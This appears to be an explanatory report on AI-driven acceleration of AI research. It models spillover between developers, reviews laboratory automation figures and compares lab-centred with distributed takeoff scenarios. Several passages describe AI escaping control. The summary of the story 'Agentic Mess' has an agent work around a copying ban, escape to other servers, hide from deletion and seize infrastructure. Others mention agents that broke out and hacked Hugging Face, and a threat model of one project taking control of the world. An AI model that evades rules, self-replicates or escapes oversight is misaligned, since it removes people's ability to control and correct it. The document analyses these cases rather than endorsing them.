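AI research needs this technology because some experiments have to follow others and because researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. In Karpathy's loop, a thousand chips could run a thousand five-minute experiments at once, but 20 improvements that each build on the last would still take at least 100 minutes. The agents in Nvidia's Agora often repeated one another's work even though they had a shared record.

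What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly P improves:

| How quickly P improves | Result, if r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than the technology it helps to develop, but more slowly than research effort | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

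Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than the difficulty of dividing up their work. If so, we can learn little about P from historical data, and an estimate of r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion. He expects automation to raise P sharply at first, because AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But this gain happens only once, and the number of AI researchers could keep growing afterward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar effect, where a growing AI workforce first takes on the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further addition helps less.

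Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If ten times as many agents made 3.2 times as much progress, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. The results would also show when extra agents start mostly duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Fixing the time helps separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

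The experiments on teams of agents described earlier don't answer the question. Park and colleagues, for example, compared groups of three and five, while a leading company might run millions of agents. An extended version of Trammell's experiment could also divide the agents among several owners and let each owner decide what to share. That would measure how much progress is lost when the agents work for different organisations.

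### Ten developers instead of one

The extension below adapts the standard equation to research with many owners. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates.

Suppose N developers have equally good software and share the world's research compute equally. Each has 1/N of the total research effort. Let s be the spillover, the fraction of another developer's work that is as useful to a developer as its own. It is 0 if nobody learns anything from anyone else, and 1 if everybody can immediately use everything. Each developer can then draw on

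(1 + s(N − 1)) / N

of the total effort. Since progress depends on effort raised to the power λ, each developer's growth rate, compared with that of a single developer holding all the compute, is

((1 + s(N − 1)) / N)^λ

With a λ of 0.5, this gives:

| Number of developers | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 |

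Ten developers who share nothing progress about a third as fast as a single developer would. If they can use half of each other's work, they progress about three-quarters as fast. At that level of sharing, going from ten developers to a hundred makes little difference, because nearly all the research each one uses comes from others. Once there are many developers, spillover matters much more than their number.

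Dividing the compute among developers does not change r. The growth rate still varies with A^(λ − β), so if progress would accelerate with one developer, it would also accelerate with ten. But software that one developer with all the compute could produce in a year would take ten developers about 16 months if they shared half their work and 38 months if they shared none.

However, this assumes s stays constant. Suppose developers became more secretive as their research became more valuable, so that s fell by 10% each time software doubled. With a very large number of developers, the research available to each would grow 1.8-fold per doubling instead of twofold. An r of 1.1 would then act like an r of 0.93, and progress would slow until developers were relying mainly on their own work. If automated researchers got better at using other people's discoveries, s would rise, which would have the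 opposite effect.

### A secretive leader

Developers are unlikely to be equal or equally open. Suppose that a leader has 40% of the compute and publishes nothing, while 20 open developers share the other 60%. Everyone can use half of the open developers' work. As fractions of the total research effort, the amounts available to each are:

Leader: 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70

Each open developer: 0.03 + 0.5 × 19 × 0.03 = 0.315

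The leader can draw on 2.2 times as much research as each of the others. With a λ of 0.5, it progresses about 1.5 times as fast from the same starting level. Changing who shares with whom makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | Leader's input | Each open developer's input | Leader's relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader publishes nothing | 0.70 | 0.315 | 1.5 |
| Leader lets the others use half of its work | 0.70 | 0.515 | 1.2 |
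| Everyone can use all of the open developers' work | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Open developers share half their work, but only with each other | 0.40 | 0.315 | 1.1 |
| Nobody shares anything | 0.40 | 0.03 | 3.7 |

The open developers gain by sharing more, even though the leader can use their discoveries too. Shutting the leader out would narrow the gap further, but that would be difficult if the open developers published their work for 20 organisations to use.

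This example also shows a limitation of the rough test for a distributed takeoff, which asks whether the other developers would keep accelerating without the leader. In this model they would, because they use none of its work. Yet the leader still pulls away from them, even though it would progress about 24% more slowly without their research.

If r is below 1, the leader runs into harder problems and slows down, and its advantage eventually settles at a fixed multiple. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.7, its software would end up about three times as good as everyone else's. If r is above 1, the gap keeps widening. Both results assume that the leader can always use half of the others' work, but a leader far ahead would already know much of what they discovered, so it would benefit less.

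### Why several owners might do better

In this model, ten developers can never progress faster than one with the same total compute, partly because the model leaves out variety in the approaches they try. If all ten try the same approach, and it has a 10% chance of working, they have a 10% chance of success between them. If they try ten different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 65%.

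Trammell considers the similarity between copies of one model a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. At a spillover of 0.5, ten separate developers would match a single one only if the variety among them made their research 1.8 times as useful. But a single company could train its models to think differently, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones.

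Separate owners could also help if large organisations coordinate badly. Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten times as many researchers as it can usefully employ. Ten companies with a tenth of the chips each could usefully employ them all. At a spillover of 0.5, each company would have 5.5 times as much useful research to draw on as the single large one. This works only if the limit applies to each organisation separately, and the large company could remove most of the advantage by splitting its researchers into independent teams.

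### While people still do some of the research

The equations so far assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before that and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on the tasks that AI can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

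Neither is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both of these to be above 1:

r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises as software improves, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that need people shrinks. The elasticity σ, which is between 0 and 1 in this model, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When η is 1, r_E equals the r in the standard model.

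Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The compute needed for a fixed task has fallen by about 60% a year, which is barely fast enough to offset the growth in research staff at the leading companies. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and attributes 46% of the growth in that length to better software. This gives an r_C of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

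Both numbers were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Measuring efficiency better would also help more than measuring anything else in the model to settle whether an explosion is possible. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it may be too optimistic.

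Partial automation could favour a distributed field for a time, because most AI researchers work outside the leading companies. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some form of AI software research. Most of them don't work on improving the most capable models, and many might not be able to. But as long as some tasks need people, a company with millions of automated researchers could still run short of human ones, and outsiders would be able to contribute work that it couldn't get by buying more chips.

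## How this differs from acceleration inside one laboratory

The leading laboratories still need people for much of their research, though by their own figures that need is shrinking quickly. Three have reported how far they have automated their research, but each measures something different, so their numbers are hard to compare.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work: agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

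OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. People also supplied most of the important ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the findings, staff in post-training and safety credited people with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers had worked out ideas with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

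Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share in February at less than 1%. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large portions under close direction, and it did none fully autonomously. An agent based on Claude sorted about 15,000 tasks into these categories, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so Anthropic's model was classifying its own contribution.

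These percentages don't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and waiting for experiments could lower it.

METR tried to measure the speed-up itself, with 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use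 of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

Allowing for flaws in the index, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight, because people answered casually and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

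The other two companies have seen less acceleration. OpenAI's tracking of frontier models shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt's article on the report, adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

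Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October report and Kavukcuoglu could both be right if AI has helped keep progress on its usual path as improvements get harder to find. But the report is better evidence because it contains measurements and the interview doesn't.

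### The two pathways compared

A laboratory that speeds itself up has different strengths from a large number of developers that speed one another up. These are the main ones:

| | One leading laboratory | Many separate developers |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Uses them for months before release | Wait for the release, and may never get full access |
| Compute | Can move a very large supply to its best project | Have a lot in total, but split among owners and mostly busy with other work |
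| Large experiments | Can test a promising idea at nearly full size | Usually need a large developer to do it |
| Private data | Keeps records of its failures, its agents' work and its customers' use | See what others choose to publish |
| Coordination | Managers can give every agent a new goal | Owners respond to prizes, reputation and profit |
| Duplication | Agents can share a complete record, though they still crowd together | Owners repeat failures that nobody published |
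| Diversity | Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas | Owners have different aims and data, but may rent the same model |
| Secrecy | Can use public research while hiding its own | Progress slows for everyone if owners stop sharing |
| Visibility to outsiders | The company decides what to reveal | Many results are public, but nobody sees everything |

Early access to models is already valuable. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by November 5, when METR's report came out. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if those models are included. Someone looking only at public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

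Running agents also costs outsiders more. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 for the median researcher and at least $5.75 million for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, while a university would have to pay the full price. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff.

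Secrecy is the clearest difference in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive.

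If McCandlish is right, only Anthropic is benefiting from methods that could have sped up the whole field, which supports the lab-centred account. But the methods could leak, or rivals could find them independently, and nobody outside Anthropic can judge how difficult that would be.

The advantages of having many developers are harder to measure than those of a single laboratory. Nobody has counted how many different approaches the world's developers are trying, or compared them with the range inside one company. A laboratory can buy some of these advantages, for example by renting a rival's model to get different ideas, while it is much harder for a university to buy the ability to run full-size experiments.

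### Would one project pull away?

In late 2008, long before research agents existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this question on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machine intelligence could transform the world very quickly, but disagreed over whether the change would begin in one place and stay there.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would be unlike any earlier source of progress. Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not make natural selection work faster. Scientists have since improved their knowledge and tools, while their brains have stayed much the same. An AI could improve the program it thinks with, then use the improved program to make further improvements.

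Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet humans can do things that no number of chimpanzees could. Apparently a fairly small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability. Chimpanzees could not copy that change or trade for it, so they did not benefit from it. He thought an AI project that found a comparable improvement might go from slightly ahead to far beyond everyone else in weeks or less.

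Hanson estimated from economic history that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every week to every month. He took this possibility seriously, but expected much of the world to take part in the growth, because people trade, copy one another and build on inventions from elsewhere. Even a very successful city or company gets most of its technology from outside.

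One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose group invented the mouse in the 1960s and did early work on hypertext. Engelbart wanted his researchers to use their own tools to build better tools. The tools were excellent, but the group did not race ahead of the computer industry, and other companies made most of the later improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the example wasn't recursive enough, because a better screen editor doesn't change its user's brain.

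The deeper disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a vast collection of knowledge and specialised methods. No project could assemble it all alone, so he expected projects that shared to beat those that didn't. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few insights into how to build a mind. He thought a project with the right design could acquire the knowledge for itself, and that parts made for other designs wouldn't fit.

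Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without using any human games and within days surpassed the programs that had beaten the best human players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that one simple design could overtake centuries of accumulated human skill without buying anything from other developers. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow game with exact rules, so success at it is weak evidence of how much knowledge a general intelligence needs.

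Modern language models give some support to both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A single general design has replaced many specialised programs, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But the models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and their efficiency has improved through many small changes that move easily between developers, which looks more like what Hanson described. The Muon optimiser, for example, went from a hobbyists' contest to use in training a model with a trillion weights.

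Yudkowsky's argument is about what will happen once AI systems do most of the research. The evidence so far doesn't settle that, because almost all of it comes from research that people directed. The figures from Anthropic are the first sign of that later stage, and they show a twofold speed-up rather than a sudden leap.

### Automated research without a single self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether recursive improvement needs a self-improving machine. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job.

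AI research can be split among separate services. One might propose designs, while others prepare data, train models, test the results or write more efficient code. When one service improves, developers can use it to build better versions of the others. People do less and less of the work, and progress accelerates, but no service has to redesign itself or pursue a goal that lasts beyond its current task. The services can eventually include one that creates new services on request, which would make the whole collection as general as a single superintelligent agent.

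Drexler's model makes a distributed takeoff easier to picture, because different companies could supply different services, much as one company now makes chips and another writes the software that runs on them. But Drexler was describing how the services might be organised, and he left open who would own them. A single company could own them all and keep the results private, and the acceleration would then still be lab-centred.

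Critics of Drexler's approach have argued that agents which plan and act over long periods will be more useful than a set of limited services, so developers will build them anyway. Events since 2019 partly support this, as developers now use the same general-purpose model to plan an experiment, write its code and interpret the result. But the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026, worked on many separate tasks under human direction. That resembles Drexler's services more than it resembles one machine rewriting itself.

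### Slow progress with a single winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that one project could pull far ahead of its competitors even in a slow takeoff. He accepted, for the sake of argument, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI's effects would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a technological lead to take control of the world if it chose to.

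He argues that the faster technology advances, the shorter the lead needed for a large advantage. In the industrial era, an army with weapons 30 years ahead of its opponent's could win easily. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at a hundred times the speed, a few months would be enough. A project that kept its discoveries secret might therefore end up far ahead even if nobody made a sudden leap.

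Kokotajlo later retracted the argument. He wrote that within months of publishing it he had found an important flaw in one of its main steps, and he recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. Its conclusion may still be true. The comparison with armies is useful as a warning that a short lead may matter a great deal, but it can't support a figure such as 30%.

It also depends on whether the lag shrinks. If rivals copied ten times as fast too, a three-year lag would fall to less than four months and represent no more progress than before.

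### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is the most detailed scenario of a takeoff centred on one laboratory. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and uses each new model internally to develop the next.

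The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes gains from extra computing power, which make up about half of all progress in the scenario. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, its older model, Agent-1, can double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. China brings its best researchers and nearly half of its AI compute together under one company, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. China also plans to steal OpenBrain's model.

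METR's findings allow a comparison between Anthropic and the scenario. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, making progress 1.8 times as fast. If half of the original progress came from compute and that half did not speed up, the algorithmic half must have gone from 0.5 to 1.3, a multiplier of 2.6. This is slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule, and Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic several months ahead. The comparison is rough because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when it already had some help from AI.

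So far, events have differed from the scenario more in who is involved than in speed. In December 2026, open-weight models were only about three months behind the best public models, and Chinese companies had released the strongest open-weight ones.

### The objection about open models

One critic thought *AI 2027*'s focus on a few closed laboratories was a serious mistake. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …* argues that powerful open models already exist, that influential companies are committed to releasing more, and that a forecast should at least explain why open models would stop mattering. The critic also complains that *AI 2027* never mentions them. This is slightly unfair, since an open-weight model in the scenario matches one of OpenBrain's products in early 2026, but it plays no further part in that year's events.

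The critic gives three reasons why open models matter even if they lag. Their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Many more groups can get them, including governments and terrorists with no interest in restraint. If the leading laboratories slowed down for safety, open models would have more time to reach dangerous abilities before anyone had built strong defences.

The same essay disputes an earlier forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that nearly all important algorithmic progress was happening inside the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing it, and he expected open models to fall further behind. The laboratories have become more secretive, but open models have caught up since the essay appeared. At the time, it cited an estimate that they were about a year behind.

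In the discussion below the essay, Kokotajlo said that a year "is already a long time in AI", and that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion would mean irrelevance. He accepted that a minor laboratory might in 2028 release an open model as good as OpenBrain's from early 2027. But by then, he said, the leaders would have vast numbers of superintelligent systems working in the economy and the armed forces. Those systems would probably find anyone who tried to make a biological weapon with the open model, and would know how to limit the damage if the attempt succeeded. He stressed that he wasn't confident about this, and that it depended on how fast the takeoff was.

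### Who leads, who can do harm and who can contribute

Kokotajlo's reply is strong as a claim about who leads if the explosion is fast enough. In an example from *AI 2027*, AI research suddenly becomes 100 times as fast, so the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every 3.65 days instead of every year. The improvements run out after perhaps five to ten halvings, which take between 18 and 37 days.

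If a competitor were three months behind, the leader's burst would finish before the competitor's began. By then, the leader's software would be 32 to 1,000 times as efficient as before. If the competitor later went through the same burst, it would reach the same limits and the gap would close. The outcome would therefore depend on what the leader did during its few months of overwhelming superiority.

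The reply is much weaker at the speeds measured so far. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a developer three months behind trails by as much progress as one six months behind once did. That is a disadvantage, but developers that far behind still sell products, attract researchers and publish useful methods.

How much damage a follower's model can do depends on its abilities and on the defences it meets. A better model elsewhere doesn't make it less capable. The critic asked why, if a system escaping human control would be terrifying in 2028, one with the same abilities would be harmless in the public's hands in 2029. Kokotajlo's answer holds only if defenders have the newest systems, use them everywhere they are needed and act in time.

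Cybersecurity is a partial test. Organisations had about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to repair their software, but this helped only those that installed the repairs. Superintelligent defenders might face the same problem if people and institutions had to carry out their advice.

An outsider with an older model can still contribute by finding something that the leader or another outsider doesn't know. This already happens, but it would become rarer if the leader had millions of agents that had already tried every idea that was easy to test. During a 100-fold burst in research speed, no outside paper could arrive in time to matter. The argument that outsiders are irrelevant therefore applies best to the end of a very fast takeoff. In the months or years before that, when research is only a few times as fast as usual, outsiders could contribute a great deal, and their work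 might affect when the burst came and who was ahead.

Important advances can also be cheap to copy. A commenter on the critic's essay gave the example of reasoning. Somebody spent about $4,500 training a model with fewer than two billion weights, and it could compete with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though it was terrible at almost everything else. If the next major advance is also cheap to copy, an early lead may not last. The lead is much safer if the advance requires training a new model on a vast cluster.

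### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). Twenty of the researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Twenty participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would vary or that companies would do both. According to the study's summary, a larger group, 17 of 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for their own use.

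The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would speed up competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers can't also run research agents. The main argument against expecting secrecy, also raised in ten interviews, was that companies need revenue and investment. One start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because the laboratories have to raise billions of dollars every year and holding back a model is expensive. In three interviews, researchers doubted that companies could keep their advantages even if they tried, because of spies, departing staff and independent discovery.

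Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees from both groups said that company researchers see unreleased results and have watched earlier doubts prove wrong, but also that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before any of the automation figures above.

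One participant predicted that companies would train a powerful model, keep it and sell cheaper versions distilled from it. Something close to that happened in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but sold Fable 5. Customers got a strong research tool, while the company kept newer ones for itself. Competition and the need for money, the two main forces the researchers identified, seem to have delayed customers' access rather than kept the models secret permanently.

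Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expected the change to happen mostly out of sight. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand people to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI agents. Anthropic's 30,000 agents were already in the lower part of that range by August.

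Ball was less sure what the agents would achieve. They might only speed up the familiar kind of progress, which most people might not notice because AI already improves faster than they can follow. Or they might change the nature of AI and the balance between its developers. If they only sped up familiar progress, a lab-centred takeoff could be well under way before outsiders recognised it, especially if the best models stayed private.

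Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, expects outsiders to play a larger part at the beginning. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, he puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He thinks this could happen without brilliant new ideas, because most progress comes from enlarging a system and fixing what breaks, and AI is getting good at such work. In an Anthropic test where models have to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

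If routine engineering is enough, anyone who can afford the agents and the chips can take part. Clark expects that within a year or two a model will train its successor from start to finish, and thinks the first demonstration may well involve a model below the frontier. Frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many skilled people. Several start-ups are pursuing the same goal, including Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million. A small company could therefore be the first to automate the whole process, but a larger one with the same method and many more chips could get most of the benefit.

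## What a distributed takeoff would look like, stage by stage

The published accounts of a distributed takeoff are much less detailed than *AI 2027*. One, an essay in *Science*, gives reasons to expect progress from many interacting agents but doesn't describe a sequence of events. Another, a short story, does describe one but relies on guesses about the technology.

### A society instead of a single mind

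*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026) predicts that intelligence will grow more like a city than like the usual picture of one machine that improves itself until it surpasses everybody. Eight billion people would work with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work, and combine the results.

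Some of their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped write. The study compared how two reasoning models and similar models without reasoning training worked through 8,262 problems. The reasoning models were much more likely to question themselves, switch perspective and reconcile conflicting views, even when the written reasoning was about the same length.

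To test whether this helped, Kim and colleagues took a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and amplified an internal feature linked to surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!" The model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers and formatting began to argue with themselves without any training in dialogue.

The rest of the evidence is historical. Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over longer periods than any one person could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from human evolution, that the decisive change was in the design of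 the brain. Both could be right, since people may have needed better brains before they could build such societies.

None of this shows who will speed up AI research. Kim and colleagues studied arguments that took place inside single models, each trained by one company. If varied perspectives help, a laboratory could get them by running thousands of different agents on its own computers. Evans and colleagues give no dates or growth rates in their essay, and they don't explain how more interaction would speed up AI research. They write that the intelligence explosion is, in a sense, already here. They evidently mean something broader than a sharp acceleration of AI progress, which makes their prediction hard to test.

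The network scientist Petter Holme replied in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) that groups can be collectively stupid too. He pointed to the diminishing returns of academic science and suggested that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly cancel out. In that case, agents trained on human knowledge would soon get stuck where people are stuck. He didn't claim to know this, and he thought people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, although his own argument used one. The mathematical records that Bianchi and colleagues reported that spring suggest that groups of agents can get past some human limits, at least when a computer can check the answer.

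### A story about open-source agents

"Agentic Mess" is a 2023 short story from the 8th AI Safety Camp, a programme for people working on AI safety projects. In the story, open-source developers build thousands of specialised agents, which send one another tasks through automated marketplaces. A small group then writes an agent that can change its own instructions and tools, and connects it to this network.

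The agent's job is to raise its scores on a set of benchmarks. It discovers that it can do more by copying itself, and it works around the rule against copying as it would a software bug. Copies escape to other servers. People delete the ones they find, which leaves the ones that hide best, and these compete for computers until much of the internet stops working. One agent eventually wins, helps people repair the damage, and ends up controlling most of the infrastructure.

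This scenario was meant as an example of how an AI could get out of control, not as a prediction. The first of its main assumptions was that open-source agents would become popular and form a network, which has largely happened. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents, is in use, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, gained over a million agent users within days of its launch in January 2026, according to Claw Times. But many of Moltbook's users discuss consciousness or invent religions, so it is still far from being a market in useful skills.

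Another assumption was that an agent could get much better by rewriting the software around its language model. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several systems that rewrite their own code, instructions or memory. It classes most of them as bounded, often because a fixed test determines which changes they keep. But a fixed test alone isn't much protection, since the agent in the story was also just trying to raise its scores. Researchers have built an experimental program that copies itself across a network, as Clark describes in his newsletter.

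The story also assumes that no leading laboratory builds AGI first, because such a system could probably stop the outbreak. There is still no clear real-life case of an open-source agent that escapes and then keeps getting better. The agents that broke out and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's own. At the end of the story, one agent wins, and by then the agents are mostly getting better at surviving rather than at AI research, so the ending isn't a distributed takeoff.

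### A scenario in four stages

The scenario below is this report's own, not a published forecast, and its thresholds are rough judgements. The stages can overlap, and parts of the third already exist although the second is incomplete.

| Stage | What it needs | Sign that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap research agents in wide use | Agents that outsiders can afford and that find real improvements with little supervision | In a typical month, agents belonging to more than 1,000 separate owners produce results that somebody else reproduces |
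| 2. Shared records that let results accumulate | Owners who publish successes and failures, and checks that keep up with them | Most reproduced improvements build on another owner's work, and owners who share beat isolated ones with the same compute |
| 3. Open-weight models improved by their users' agents | Developers who put those agents' discoveries into new releases | A new release owes a measurable part of its gains to such discoveries, and does better research than the last one on the same budget |
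| 4. Shorter cycles | Returns to research effort above 1 across the field, without growing secrecy | Public methods double software efficiency three times in a row on the same hardware, each time faster than before |

### Stage one: cheap research agents in wide use

Interest in research agents is widespread. OSSInsight's *54,000 Stars in 19 Days* (2026) describes how quickly people bookmarked Karpathy's autoresearch on GitHub, and by June 10 they had copied the code 12,439 times. Neither number measures how many people ran it or found anything.

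Businesses can also buy automated research from Autoscience, a start-up that raised $14 million. Its agents read public papers and run experiments to improve customers' models. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told Semafor that AI systems can read 17,000 papers and pick out the relevant ones. The company often sets 100 agents to work independently on one problem and keeps the best result, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. Cowan says the agents produce so many ideas that the hard part is now putting them into a customer's model.

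Research with a clear score is probably close to stage one. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest drew enough participants for stage one, but it lasted only eight weeks and much of the computing power was free.

This stage is most likely to stall because agents have poor judgement when there is no score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote them listed the papers' main questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

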